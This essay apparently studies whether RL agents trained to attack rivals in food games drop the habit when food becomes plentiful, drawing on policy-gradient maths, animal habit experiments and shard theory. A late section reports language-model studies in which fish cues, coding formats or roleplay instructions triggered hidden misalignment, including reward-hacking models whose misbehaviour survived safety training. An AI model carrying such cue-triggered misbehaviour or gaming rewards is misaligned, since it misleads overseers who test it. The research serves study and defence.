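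The table shows how many updates it takes for the attack probability to fall to one half.

| Starting attack probability | Step size × cost = 0.1 | Step size × cost = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 133 | 1,328 |
| 0.99 | 1,082 | 10,818 |
| 0.999 | 10,128 | 101,281 |

These numbers come from treating the updates as a continuous process. If o = p/(1 − p) is the starting odds of an attack, the number of updates is

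(o − 1/o + 2 ln o) ÷ (step size × cost)

For a strong habit the first term dominates, so the unlearning time is roughly proportional to 1/(1 − p). It is also inversely proportional to the reward lost per attack. Cutting that loss to a tenth makes unlearning take ten times as long here, whereas it added only 21 attacks for the value learner.

Most of the training passes before the attack rate drops noticeably. Of the 10,128 updates needed by an agent that starts out attacking 99.9% of the time, about 9,000 are spent lowering that rate to 99%. After 5,000 updates, the agent still attacks 99.8% of the time. Someone who measured the retained share then would find it close to 1 and could easily conclude that training had no effect.

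At zero cost the gradient is zero at every p. Nothing pushes the habit out, however long training runs.

The same formula holds with more actions and more situations. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) shows that for a softmax policy, which turns logits into probabilities as above, each action's logit changes in proportion to the action's probability times its advantage, and to how often the agent is in that situation. In a rich world where agents mostly stand and eat, they may rarely meet a rival in the situations where they used to attack, and then training has few chances to weaken the habit. If each situation has its own logits, those for a situation that never comes up don't change. In a neural network, training on other situations can still change them.

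### How a worse action can protect the habit

With a third action available, an attack habit can grow even though attacking isn't the best choice. In an example from Mei and colleagues, three actions earn 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, and the policy starts by choosing them with probabilities of 1%, 5% and 94%. It first moved toward the second-best action and then took more than 7,000 updates to leave it, although every update used the exact gradient. When they swapped the first two starting probabilities, the policy was close to the best one after 100 updates.

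Suppose the three actions are eating, attacking and standing still, and an agent attacks 98% of the time and does each of the others 1% of the time. Its average reward is 0.893. Attacking earns 0.9, so it has a small positive advantage, because standing still lowers the average. Since attacking is also by far the most likely action, its logit rises more than six times as fast as the logit for eating, and the probability of eating falls at first. Most of the eight actions in Gathering are pointless at any given moment, so an agent that learned by policy gradient there could run into the same problem.

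Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, propose an update rule that removes this trap. It weights each action's contribution by the action's advantage and how surprising it is, so rare actions that do worse than average count for almost nothing, while rare actions that do better keep at least half their weight. Mei and Osband prove that a policy following this rule always reaches the best policy when every situation has its own logits. They also give an example showing that the policy can get stuck when situations share parameters, as in a neural network. But in an image-classification task with a small shared network, the new rule still recovered from bad starting points faster than the ordinary rule.

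The new rule doesn't help, though, when the agent has only one alternative to attacking. In the two-action example, it gives a push proportional to c p²(1 − p). The factor 1 − p remains, so an agent that almost always attacks still learns slowly. The rule removes only the part of the delay that comes from worse actions.

The delay can in principle be far longer than in any of these examples. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2021) proves that in some problems the number of updates needed to converge is at least the number of situations raised to a power that grows exponentially with the agent's time horizon. This holds even with exact gradients and a reasonable starting policy. The result describes the worst case, and a food game may well be far from it. But agents need a long horizon to learn attacks whose benefit arrives late,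 so the dependence on the horizon is still a concern.

### A policy that did not recover

The calculations above assume exact gradients, but real agents have to estimate gradients from the actions they take. An agent that attacks with probability 0.999 tries something else about once in 1,000 decisions, so most of its experience contains no information about the reward it would get from not attacking.

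*An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (Garg, Tosatto and colleagues, 2021) tested a policy that initially chose an action over 99.99% of the time, although that action earned 0 on average and another earned 1. After 1,000 steps, neither the standard method nor a version that used the exact gradient had learned anything.

They also let a policy become near-certain on its own and then changed the environment, which is closer to our question. In MountainCar, an agent drives an underpowered car back and forth until it gets up a hill. Halfway through 200,000 steps of training, the researchers swapped the effects of the left and right actions. With the settings that had worked best before the swap, the standard method's average performance over 50 runs never recovered. On a second control task, the difference between methods was smaller.

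The paper's own method did recover, partly because it responds when rewards fall below the agent's running prediction. After the swap, everything went worse than predicted, so the method lowered the agent's preference for whatever it did. Because the policy was nearly certain, this was mostly its usual action. The action probabilities became more even, and the agent began to try other actions.

However, when scarcity gives way to plenty, even an agent that wastes time on attacks eats more than it used to. Its predictions of reward are then too low, so everything it does turns out better than expected. Under Garg and colleagues' method, this should at first strengthen the most common action, which is the attack. They found that starting with predictions that were too low made their method worse than the standard one, even when the policy wasn't near-certain to begin with. So a method that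 helps agents drop habits when rewards fall might make them keep habits longer when rewards rise. Nobody seems to have tested this in a game with rivals.

### What entropy bonuses, exploration and forgetting change

Designers often add an entropy bonus, an extra reward for keeping the action probabilities spread out. If τ is the size of the bonus, the gradient in the two-action case becomes

−p(1 − p)(c + τθ)

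The entropy bonus acts like an additional cost that grows as the policy becomes more deterministic, but it is multiplied by the same factor p(1 − p). With a step size of 1, a cost of 0.1 and τ at 0.01, an agent starting at p = 0.999 still needs about 6,400 updates to fall to one half, compared with 10,128 without the bonus. Mei and colleagues prove that an entropy bonus speeds up learning in the long run, at a rate that still depends on the probability of the least likely action. In Garg and colleagues' tests with changed controls, adding the bonus did not seem to improve the standard method.

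The bonus matters more when attacks don't reduce the agent's reward, because nothing else then influences its choices. But the bonus pushes toward even probabilities, so the agent ends up attacking half the time if there are two equally good actions, or one time in eight if there are eight. With the same bonus, the native baseline would reach the same attack rate, so the retained share would fall to zero even though attacks remained common.

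Random exploration helps a value learner discover that eating has become worthwhile, but it helps a policy-gradient agent less. If the agent acts at random on a tenth of its steps and follows its policy on the rest, exploration just scales the exact gradient down by a tenth. The agent gets better information about its alternatives, but because the factor p(1 − p) remains, a near-certain policy still changes slowly.

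Forgetting can remove an attack habit even when reward doesn't. Suppose each update shrinks the logit θ by 0.1%, a crude stand-in for weight decay, which is a common technique that pulls a network's weights toward zero. The attack probability then falls from 0.999 to 0.9 in about 1,150 updates, even if attacking carries no penalty, because the shrinkage doesn't depend on p(1 − p). Like the entropy bonus, the shrinkage moves the attack probability toward 0.5. In a real network, many situations share the same weights, so practice at eating could accidentally weaken or strengthen an attack habit.

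### Costly and free attacks in the survival game

If losses from attacking matter this much, agents should stop attacking where they lose a lot by killing, and may continue where they lose nothing. Fanti's survival game allows a rough check because its versions differ mainly in how much an agent loses by killing. Versions 1 and 2 in the table are the two from the first section. All four versions had two agents and 10 million steps of training.

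| Version | Reward | Episode ends when | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 per step alive | both are dead | Agents attack almost anyone in reach |
| 2 | +1 per step alive, −1 for a dead agent | one is left | Kills almost vanish |
| 3 | As in 2, with boxes in the room | one is left | Agents use the weapon on boxes; few kills |
| 4 | As in 3, plus 100 for a kill and −100 for dying | one is left | Kills rise slowly but stay rare |

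In version 2, a killer gives up future points worth up to 100 at the moment of the kill, given Fanti's discount factor of 0.99. That is a large loss, and kills declined over training. In version 1, where a killer gives up nothing, kills rose early in training and then stayed roughly level, with a lot of noise.

This fits the theory, except for the early rise in version 1. If attacking had no effect on reward in that version, training should have made it neither more nor less common, so the rise suggests that attacking brought these agents some small benefit.

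The version with teams is in some ways a better test. Fanti also trained two teams of two under the rule of version 2, and the episode ended when only one team was left. Killing one opponent no longer ended the episode, so a kill reduced the attacker's reward much less. These agents almost always attacked opponents in reach, after both 4 million and 10 million steps. Fanti points out that teammates share their reward, so losing a teammate didn't directly reduce it either.

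Version 4 is harder to explain, because kills stayed rare even though each one earned 100 points. Fanti suggests that staying alive earned more than the bonus, but with this discount factor the two should have been about equal. The agents in this version also followed the safe zone less reliably, so they may have learned less well.

None of these agents changed rules partway through. The attacks that disappeared in version 2 were presumably clumsy attacks by agents that had never learned to fight, and whose probability of attacking was well below certainty, where the gradient is strong. An agent that had already trained for 10 million steps under version 1 would start version 2 with a much firmer habit. Attacking would lose it a lot of reward, which speeds up unlearning, but the speed would also depend on how firm the habit was. Fanti didn't measure attack probabilities.

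### Learning restraint too late

In the examples so far, the agent could keep learning for as long as it needed. In Tree Gridworld, a game in which Shah and colleagues let an agent keep training, the agent's behavior can destroy what it would have to learn from. The world is a 10 by 10 grid with up to 10 trees. The agent gets 1 point for each tree it chops, and new trees appear faster when more are standing. The probability that a new tree appears at each step is about 0.29 with nine trees left, about 0.09 with one, and one in a million with none. The agent learns continuously from 256 copies of the world and never starts over.

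At first the agent acted at random and rarely chopped anything. Its reward rose as it got better at chopping, and it kept chopping even when only one to three trees remained. Most of the copies lost all their trees, and the agent then earned almost nothing for a long time. Eventually it learned to leave the last few trees alone, and the trees came back. By the end it chopped only when about seven or more were standing. Runs with other random seeds showed the same pattern.

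Up to its first peak, all the agent's experience favored chopping faster. The harm from chopping too many trees appeared only once the agent was good enough at chopping to do so. By then it had little left to learn from, because with all 256 copies of the environment bare, a new tree would appear in one of them only about once every 3,900 steps. When the researchers set the chance of regrowth on bare ground to zero, the agent never recovered.

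Chopping is directly rewarded, so it isn't an instrumental habit like attacking. The lesson for attacks is that an agent that permanently removed a partner, such as the player who cleans the river in Clean Up, would also lose its chance to learn that this partner was worth keeping. If tagged players return after 25 steps, the agent gets another chance each time one comes back.

### The test behind the word "habit"

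Psychologists test whether a behavior is a habit by making its reward worthless and seeing whether the animal still works for it, which is a stricter standard than whether the behavior is slow to change. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind for free. They then gave some rats an aversion to the earned food and others an aversion to the free food. When the rats were later allowed to press the lever but received no food, those with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the others.

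Withholding the food keeps the rats from learning during the test that pressing now leads to something unpleasant. If they press less, they must be using what they already know, that the lever leads to this food and that they no longer want it. Freezing an agent's policy similarly prevents it from learning during the test. A test of a frozen policy shows whether the agent responds to the change at all, while the calculations above estimate how fast it learns to respond.

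The rats in this experiment passed, so their pressing was not a habit in the strict sense. After much longer training, rats in other studies kept pressing for food they no longer wanted. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, explain both results by assuming that the brain has two ways of choosing actions. The model-free way stores a single value for each action, much like the Q above, without recording what the reward was. Spoiling the food therefore doesn't change the stored value until the animal acts and is disappointed. The model-based way works out, step by step, what each action would lead to and what that result is worth now, so it can respond to a change immediately.

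In the theory of Daw and colleagues, the brain uses whichever system is more certain of its answer. Early on, that is the model-based system, because it makes better use of limited experience. But each step it looks ahead adds error, so after long practice the brain relies on stored values for actions several steps from the reward. This fits findings in rats. Heavily trained rats kept pressing the lever for unwanted food but went less often to the tray where the food arrives, which is one step closer to eating, though the evidence for the drop in tray visits is somewhat weaker. Rats trained on two different actions for two different foods stayed sensitive to whether they still wanted each food, even after long training. Daw and colleagues attribute this to the rats having less experience with each action.

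Under this theory, stored values would come to control a well-practiced attack that is several steps away from the apples it secures. But the agents in Gathering have only stored values, so their attacks are habits in the strict sense from the first successful one, and more training can't make them more habitual. In the two-action calculation above, extra practice makes an attack harder to remove only for the policy-gradient agent.

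A model-based agent could drop the habit much faster. If it understood how apples grow, it could add the new supply to its model and work out, without firing once, that lining up a shot now loses apples. It would still have to notice that the supply had changed and model its rival accurately. If it wrongly expected the rival to shoot first, it would keep attacking.

Plentiful food also differs from spoiled food because the agent still wants apples, but attacking no longer gets it more of them. Psychologists have a second test for this, called contingency degradation, in which the action stops producing the reward or even prevents it.

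### Doubts about habits in people

The idea that long practice turns purposeful actions into habits has held up poorly in experiments on people. In one 2009 study, volunteers who trained for three days kept pressing a key for a snack they had just eaten their fill of, while those who trained for one day cut back. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts to produce such an effect of longer training. In one attempt, 74 students learned to press a pedal to avoid a mild electric shock, with 6 training trials for some and 99 for others. The researchers then disconnected one of the two electrodes, which made one pedal useless. The students with more practice were no more likely to keep pressing it.

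Contingency degradation has not worked better, as the title of *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) suggests. Even in animals, long training produces habits less reliably than textbook accounts imply. The review *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* notes that in many studies, actions did not become habits despite extensive training.

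Some researchers have replied that people form habits so quickly that one day of training is enough. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected instead that many participants still wanted the food, for example to eat later. The researchers therefore used money, and turned one of two rewards into a loss. Among 107 participants, three days of training did not produce more habit-like behavior than one day. About two thirds clearly cut back on the key that now lost them money (40 of the 52 with three days of training and 31 of the 55 with one). Some of those who kept pressing had apparently misunderstood the instructions. Those who kept pressing also tended to rate the losing outcome as less unpleasant, but the correlation was moderate, at 0.32, so this probably doesn't account for everyone.

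These results don't show how fast a neural network unlearns an attack. People can plan, and they do seem to show habits when researchers force them to respond very quickly. But the mistake that Vázquez-Millán and colleagues describe is just as easy to make with agents. The tagging in the Commons Game, for example, only looked like an old habit. Researchers should check that attacking no longer benefits the agent before they count how many updates it takes to remove the habit. A simple test is to disable one agent's weapon in the new setting, let that agent adapt, and see whether it ends up with more apples or fewer.

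## Whether the habit depends on cues in the situation

An agent that stops attacking in a rich world may still have the habit. Its attacks may depend on cues that were present when attacking brought reward, such as low health or bare ground nearby, and may return when those cues do. The agent may also attack as often as before in a world that looks just like the old one, even if attacking no longer brings reward there.

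### How reward could tie attacks to cues

AI alignment researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed shard theory in 2022 to explain how learned behavior comes to depend on context, mainly as a theory of human values. A shard is a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in contexts like those in which reward strengthened it. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner worked, gives the example of a person who sees a friend smile. The sight triggers reward in the brain. The brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to meet the friend or tell a joke, and those thoughts come up more easily in similar situations.

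On this view, reward changes the learner, but the learner need not want it or even know about it. When an agent in Gathering removes a rival and then eats, the reward makes the agent more likely to fire in similar situations. This doesn't necessarily mean that the agent now has the goal of collecting apples, from which it could later work out that firing no longer helps.

According to the theory, several shards can be active at once and compete to determine what the agent does next. An apple beside the agent might activate an eating shard while a rival in view activates an attack shard. In a world with plenty of apples, the eating shard would usually determine the agent's action, even if the attack shard were as strong as before.

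A small model shows how the link between cue and attack could form. Imagine Gathering with a health bar, and an agent that chooses between attacking and eating. Its attack probability is p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), the same formula as for the policy-gradient agent above, but the score z now depends on what the agent observes:

z = b + w₁ (if a red rival is in view) + w₂ (if health is low) + w₃ (if few apples are in view)

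The weight b counts in every situation, and each of the others counts only when its cue is present. If attacking earns g more reward than eating, policy-gradient training changes each weight at the rate g p(1 − p) while it counts and leaves it unchanged while its cue is absent.

Suppose b starts at −3 and the other weights at 0, so that the agent attacks about 5% of the time. During training, all three cues are always present and attacking increases the agent's reward. Training continues until z reaches 3. Each of the four weights contributes equally to this rise of 6, increasing by 1.5, so b ends at −1.5 and each cue's weight at 1.5. The agent then behaves as follows in new situations.

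| Cues present | Score z | Attack probability |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 3 | 95% |
| Any two | 1.5 | 82% |
| Any one | 0 | 50% |
| None | −1.5 | 18% |

Training ties attacking to low health as strongly as to the shortage of apples, although low health may have had nothing to do with why the attacks earned reward. Some of the habit is also stored in b, and that part applies in every situation.

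The result changes if, during training, the agent also meets red rivals while it is healthy and surrounded by apples, and loses reward when it attacks them. If it then attacks 5% of the time in that situation and 95% of the time when all three cues are present, b is back at −3, the red rival has a weight of 0, and low health and few apples have a weight of 3 each. A red rival alone no longer sets off attacks. But because low health and few apples always occurred together, training provides no evidence of which one matters, and the agent attacks half the time when only one of them is present.

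Real networks learn their own features, whereas the model adds up a short list of labeled cues. A network may rely on one feature and ignore another that would have worked equally well. For example, the agents that found a yellow line watched only its green signal. The model does show why attacks can follow cues even when nobody designed them to. Training changes only the weights of the cues active at the time, and those weights contain no record of why the attack was rewarded.

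The argument applies to deep Q-networks as well as policy-gradient agents. Once a deep Q-network's weights are frozen, its estimate of each action's value depends only on its input. If the screen looks the same as it did when a shot was worth taking, the estimate for the shot is just as high.

### Three ways to change the game

An agent might also attack for one of two reasons other than a cue-dependent habit. It may have learned a single goal, removing rivals, which it pursues wherever it can. Or, like the model-based agent in the previous section, it may use what it knows about the game to recalculate which actions earn reward. All three explanations predict the same behavior in the original game but different behavior when the cues or rewards change.

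| Change to the game | Attacks depend on cues | Single goal of removing rivals | Agent recalculates what pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same cues, new payoff | Continue | Continue | Stop |
| New cues, old payoff | Become rarer | Continue | Continue |
| New cues, new payoff | Become rarer | Continue | Stop |

A designer could change the payoff without changing the cues by letting tagged players return after 1 step instead of 25. The screen would look the same when the agent decides whether to fire. In the poor world from the Gathering example, a hit would then gain the attacker 0.05 apples, while aiming would still lose it 0.5. An agent with the weights in the first table would continue to attack 95% of the time. An agent that recalculates the payoff would stop once it had learned how soon players return.

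To change the cues but keep the old payoff, the designer could keep the long removals and the shortage of apples, color the rival blue, and test the agent at full health. Only one of the three cues remains, so the attack probability drops to 50%, although attacking is as useful as before. An agent that wants rivals gone would also attack the blue player, if it recognized that player as a rival. The retained share doesn't help in this test, because agents trained from the start in the new setting would also attack often, so plain attack rates are the better measure.

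When the agent instead meets a blue rival at full health among plentiful apples, both the cues and the payoff are new. The cue-driven agent attacks 18% of the time, and the recalculating agent hardly ever does. The two would be difficult to tell apart in practice, since a slightly different b would bring the 18% close to zero.

The obvious experiment, training an agent under scarcity and then moving it into abundance, is hard to interpret. The extra apples change the payoff, but the agent can usually see them, so they also change its cues. If the attack rate falls, the agent may have worked out that attacking is pointless, or it may simply be missing its old cues. An agent that was only missing its cues could start attacking again as soon as its health was low and it wandered onto a bare patch.

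The middle column applies if the agent's learned goal is to remove rivals. An agent that could plan and whose only goal was to collect apples would be the recalculating agent in the last column.

### A maze agent with two destinations

No one seems to have run these three tests on a combat agent, but researchers have run something like the test with new cues and the old payoff on a maze agent. It was one of the agents Langosco and colleagues trained to find cheese, and during its training the cheese was always in the 5 by 5 squares of the top right corner. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied where it went when the cheese could be anywhere. Turner supervised the work, so the evidence comes from proponents of shard theory.

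The test was limited to about 5,000 mazes in which the path to the cheese split from the path to the corner, so the agent had to choose. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. In many of the others it headed for the corner, where there was nothing. The agent's choice depended on the maze, whereas an agent with only the corner as its goal would always have ignored the cheese, and one that worked out where the reward was would always have gone to it.

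A statistical model correctly predicted the agent's choice in 82.4% of mazes using three distances: from the cheese to the corner, and from the fork to the cheese both in steps and in a straight line. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right in 71.4%, so the distances removed a little over a third of the errors. The distance between the cheese and the corner was the most useful, and accuracy fell to 75.9% without it. The farther the cheese was from its old place, the less likely the agent was to go there. An attack habit might similarly weaken as the scene looks less like training.

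An agent that always valued both the cheese and the corner, and preferred whichever it could reach sooner, would also make choices that depend on distance. Its preferences would be fixed, so nothing would need to switch on or off. Straight-line distance could separate the two explanations, because a good planner's choices should depend only on the number of steps through the maze. Mini and colleagues found that cheese closer in a straight line attracted the agent more, even at the same number of steps, and concluded that seeing the cheese nearby activates the pursuit of it.

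The evidence that straight-line distance matters is weaker. Leaving it out lowered accuracy only from 82.4% to 81.7%, and the researchers were more cautious about its influence than about that of the step count. In all 13 networks they trained with corner areas of different sizes, more steps to the cheese made the agent less likely to pursue it, but a longer straight-line distance did so in only nine.

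Mini and colleagues also examined a layer about halfway through the network. It has 128 channels, each a grid of numbers that roughly corresponds to the maze, and 11 of them tracked the position of the cheese. When the researchers replaced the values in those 11 channels with values from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else, the agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. Setting a single number in one channel to a high value often sent the agent to the corresponding spot in the maze.

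The researchers could also weaken the agent's tendency to go to one destination without removing its tendency to go to the other. They measured how the network's activity differed with and without cheese in a maze, then subtracted that difference while the agent was moving. The agent then often ignored the cheese and continued toward the corner. The subtraction usually had the same effect as hiding the cheese, so the channels may represent where the cheese is rather than how much the agent is drawn to it.

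The same ambiguity would arise with a combat agent. If researchers erased the signal for "rival" and the attacks stopped, they would have learned only that the agent doesn't shoot at what it can't detect. A more informative test would leave the rival in view and edit the signal for nearby food to indicate scarcity. If the agent then fired as it does when food is scarce, even though food was plentiful, its attacks would depend on that signal and not on the actual amount of food.

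### Is shard theory hard to refute?

Shard theory has no precise definition of a shard and no procedure for finding one in a network, so it is easy to explain any result after the fact. One can say that an agent attacked because its attack shard was active, or that it didn't attack because that shard was inactive or another shard had more influence.

Defenders can answer that the theory makes predictions that could fail. A shard should be active in contexts like those in which reward strengthened it, so an agent that attacked only when it was starving should not attack most when it is well fed. This is a fair reply as long as someone decides in advance which contexts count as alike. In the cue model above, for example, attacks should become rarer with each cue that a tester removes, and it would count against the model if they didn't. But networks can generalize in odd ways, as with the agents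 that treated a green line as a substitute for a yellow one, and a researcher who chooses the cues after seeing the results can make nearly any result fit the theory.

The theory also allows for shards that are more than reflexes. *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, a forum discussion, starts from one forum member's nine-thesis summary of the theory. One thesis is that shards generally care about things in the agent's model of the world, not raw sensations. An attack shard of that kind could be about rivals in general, in which case a blue rival would activate it as readily as a red one. The agent would then keep attacking when the cues changed but the payoff stayed the same, just as an agent with a single learned goal would.

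Another of the nine theses is that agentic shards, meaning those that plan and pursue a goal across many contexts, will eventually take control. A contributor to the discussion had long objected that shard theory wouldn't describe an agent for long, because a more agentic shard would take over, and was now unsure whether this was a criticism or part of the theory. The effect on attack habits depends heavily on which shard takes over. A shard for collecting apples could suppress attacks that waste time, while a shard for removing rivals could lead the agent to hunt them in places where no cue would have provoked it before. Shard theory doesn't specify how simple reactions combine into something that plans, so we can't predict from the theory alone which of these would happen.

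Some critics see little new in shard theory, since researchers have long described neural networks as collections of rules of thumb. They are largely right about the part this section relies on, the link between attacks and cues. That link follows from how policy-gradient training works, and someone who rejects the rest of the theory could still accept it.

A stronger objection is that varied training should remove habits that depend on accidental cues. As an agent faces more kinds of tasks, fewer cues accompany reward in all of them, so a policy that follows reward itself should do better than one that follows a cue. As with the coin in CoinRun, this holds only if training includes situations where the cue appears without the payoff, or the payoff without the cue.

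Another contributor to the forum discussion thinks the theory describes fairly well how current language models make decisions, but that more intelligence and reflection would by default produce systems that maximize some goal, or that treat reward as the goal. If so, agents would stop depending on cues as they became more capable. A capable combat agent might detect that it fires whenever its health is low and evaluate whether that still makes sense. The discussion offers opinions but no experiments.

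### Poisoned recipes and the sea

The best-controlled evidence on cues comes from experiments with language models. These models did not learn to fight, and their misbehavior was not a means to food or survival, so the results are evidence only about whether a learned behavior can stay hidden until a cue triggers it.

A language model trained further on a narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code without saying so, may start to misbehave on unrelated topics, for example by giving dangerous advice or praising Nazis. This effect is called emergent misalignment. Mixing harmless examples into the training data seems to prevent it. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the misbehavior was gone or only hidden.

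Researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on cooking recipes. Every recipe with fish or seafood contained something poisonous, such as crushed oleander leaves on baked cod, and all the other recipes were safe. In different versions of the training set, 10%, 20% or 30% of the recipes were poisonous. The researchers then asked the models eight questions unrelated to recipes, each in a plain version and in one that mentioned fish or the sea, and collected 100 answers to each.

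Three of the questions show the pattern for GPT-4o with 20% poisonous recipes:

| Question | Misaligned answers, plain version | Misaligned answers, sea version |
|---|---|---|
| How to make a quick buck (in the maritime industry) | 0% | 4.3% |
| Guests from history for a (seafood) dinner party | 0% | 1.4% |
| Being bored on a road trip (fishing trip) | 0% | 8.7% |

The plain versions are the control, since the same model answered nearly the same question. The model also matched the original GPT-4o on a standard truthfulness test that didn't mention the sea, so anyone who checked it only with ordinary questions would have found nothing wrong.

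Poison and fish always went together in training, so it is unsurprising that the model misbehaved only around fish. But around fish it also gave bad advice about money and boredom, which was not in the training examples. The cue had become linked to a broad tendency to misbehave, not just to poisoning recipes. This is speculation, but an attack habit might spread in a similar way, so that low health made an agent hostile in ways it had never practiced.

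The separation was also incomplete, since GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to several of the plain questions even when only 10% of its recipes were poisonous. In the cue model, this means that b accounts for some of the habit.

### Retraining where the cue is absent

Further training can make a habit disappear from ordinary tests while leaving much of it in place when its cues are present. In the cue model, if the agent from the first table is trained in situations with none of the three cues, where attacking loses reward, only b changes. Once b has fallen from −1.5 to −4, the agent attacks less than 2% of the time in those situations. With all three cues present, its score is −4 + 4.5 = 0.5, and it still attacks 62% of the time.

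In a comparable experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code and then trained it on up to 10,000 examples of harmless, helpful chat. Afterward it gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When they added an instruction to write the answer as a piece of Python text, a format that resembles the coding tasks, 0.41% of answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without the instruction. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers with the same instruction.

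The remaining 0.41% is only about 10 answers out of 2,400 (eight questions, 100 answers to each, three separately trained models), and most of them came from two of the questions. The chat examples had therefore also removed nearly all of the misbehavior that appeared with the cue, which is much more than the cue model would predict. But similar experiments with other chat data and with another model, DeepSeek-V3.1, gave consistent results, so the difference is probably not due to chance.

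Mixing in the harmless examples from the start was much less effective. When 20% of the training examples were insecure code and the rest were harmless chat, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time with the coding instruction and less than 0.4% of the time without it. Even with 90% insecure code, it rarely gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions. A model can fit such a mixture by behaving differently in code and chat, and nothing in the mixture penalizes bad behavior in code.

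More of the learned behavior persisted in a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, which Dubiński and colleagues summarize. The study used reinforcement learning, which is closer to how combat agents learn. The models had learned to cheat on tasks in ways that earned reward, and had become misaligned more broadly. They then received safety training based on human feedback, with prompts that resembled ordinary chat. Afterward, the misalignment disappeared on chat-like tests, but as much as 70% of it remained when the models acted as agents. That figure comes from the worst result among several tests. Cheating also earned these models reward directly, unlike an instrumental attack.

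The cues that bring a behavior back can be hard to guess. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a set of harmless examples plus 90 answers that matched the biography of Adolf Hitler, all with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Such an instruction is meant to give the model a reason for the odd answers, so that it behaves normally when the instruction is missing. Most of the resulting models almost always gave their name as Hitler with the instruction and rarely or never did so without it. But the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also made models answer "Hitler" at substantial rates. Another instruction, "When roleplaying, be funny!", had no effect on some of the models and made others answer "Hitler" up to 90% of the time, although the models differed only in their random seed. The models seem to have responded more to a few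 words shared with the training instruction than to what the new instructions meant.

Combat agents might depend on cues less than these language models did, because they learn from their own actions, whereas most of the models learned from text that something else had written. Dubiński and colleagues compared these two ways of learning by training GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions. When the prompt included the exact instruction from training, 11.6% of the model's answers to other questions were misaligned if it had learned from its own false answers, and 21.6% if it had learned from another model's. In a version of the experiment with other models, learning from its own answers made DeepSeek-V3.1 much less misaligned than learning from another model's, but made no difference for Qwen3-32B.

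Someone who retrains an attacking agent in a rich world could easily repeat the mistake of testing it only in the conditions used for retraining. If the agent was well fed and surrounded by apples during retraining, it got little practice at being hungry near a rival. A better test would put it on a bare patch of an otherwise rich map, with low health and a familiar rival in view, and count how often it fires.

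## What happens when combat-trained agents meet unfamiliar players

The original Gathering study comes closest to testing how trained attackers behave when apples are plentiful. After training, Leibo and colleagues sorted their policies into an aggressive group, which had learned where apples were scarce and tagged players stayed out for a long time, and a peaceful group, which had learned where apples were plentiful and removals were short. They then paired policies from the two groups at every combination of apple supply and removal time they tested, so aggressive policies trained under scarcity also played where apples were plentiful.

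The purpose was to find out what kind of conflict the game creates. For each setting, the researchers drew policies from the groups, let them play an episode, recorded the rewards, and repeated this until the averages settled. This gave four payoffs:

- R, for a peaceful policy that faces a peaceful one
- T, for an aggressive policy that faces a peaceful one
- S, for a peaceful policy that faces an aggressive one
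- P, for an aggressive policy that faces an aggressive one

Leibo and colleagues call a setting a social dilemma if R is larger than both P and S, 2R is larger than T + S, and players have at least one of two motives to attack, greed or fear. Greed (T > R) means that attacking a peaceful player earns more than leaving it alone. Fear (P > S) means that a player facing an attacker does better by attacking too.

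Most of the social dilemmas involved both greed and fear, which makes them versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Greed comes from the chance to remove the rival and eat all the apples. Fear arises because a peaceful player facing an aggressive one never gets time alone with the apples, while two aggressive players typically take turns tagging each other, so each gets some.

The study reports these payoffs but not how often the aggressive policies fired in rich worlds, and one can't infer the firing rate from the payoffs. If an aggressive policy earned almost as much as a peaceful one there, it might have stopped firing, or it might have fired only when doing so didn't reduce its payoff.

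### When an agent attacks because it is under attack

When food becomes plentiful, fear can remain a reason to attack after greed no longer is. In the illustrative Gathering numbers used earlier, lining up a shot takes 10 steps, a hit removes a player for 25 steps, and a player can collect at most 0.2 apples a step. Suppose an aggressive player starts aiming whenever its rival is in the game, and two aggressive players each win half of their duels. Over 1,000 steps, a player then collects the following number of apples.

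| Player and rival | Poor world (0.1 apples a step) | Rich world (1 apple a step) |
|---|---|---|
| Peaceful, facing peaceful (R) | 50 | 200 |
| Aggressive, facing peaceful (T) | 71 | 143 |
| Aggressive, facing aggressive (P) | 36 | 71 |
| Peaceful, facing aggressive (S) | 29 | 57 |

In the poor world, attacking is better whatever the rival does. (The example narrowly misses the third condition for a social dilemma, because an attacker and its victim together eat as many apples as two peaceful players.) In the rich world, attacking a peaceful player loses 57 apples, so greed is no longer a reason to attack. But fighting back against an aggressive rival still gains 14 apples.

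The gain comes from time spent alone with the apples. Each round of fighting lasts 35 steps. A player that fights back wins every second round and then eats for 25 steps, which averages 12.5 steps per round. A player that doesn't fight back can eat only during the 10 steps its rival spends aiming. If removals lasted less than 20 steps, fear would disappear as well.

Suppose two aggressive agents move from the poor world to the rich one together. Both would collect 200 apples if they stopped fighting, but if only one of them stops, its total drops from 71 to 57. Each agent therefore does best by attacking as long as the other does. A high attack rate in this match doesn't show whether either agent is following an outdated habit, because a policy that fires at everyone would behave the same way.

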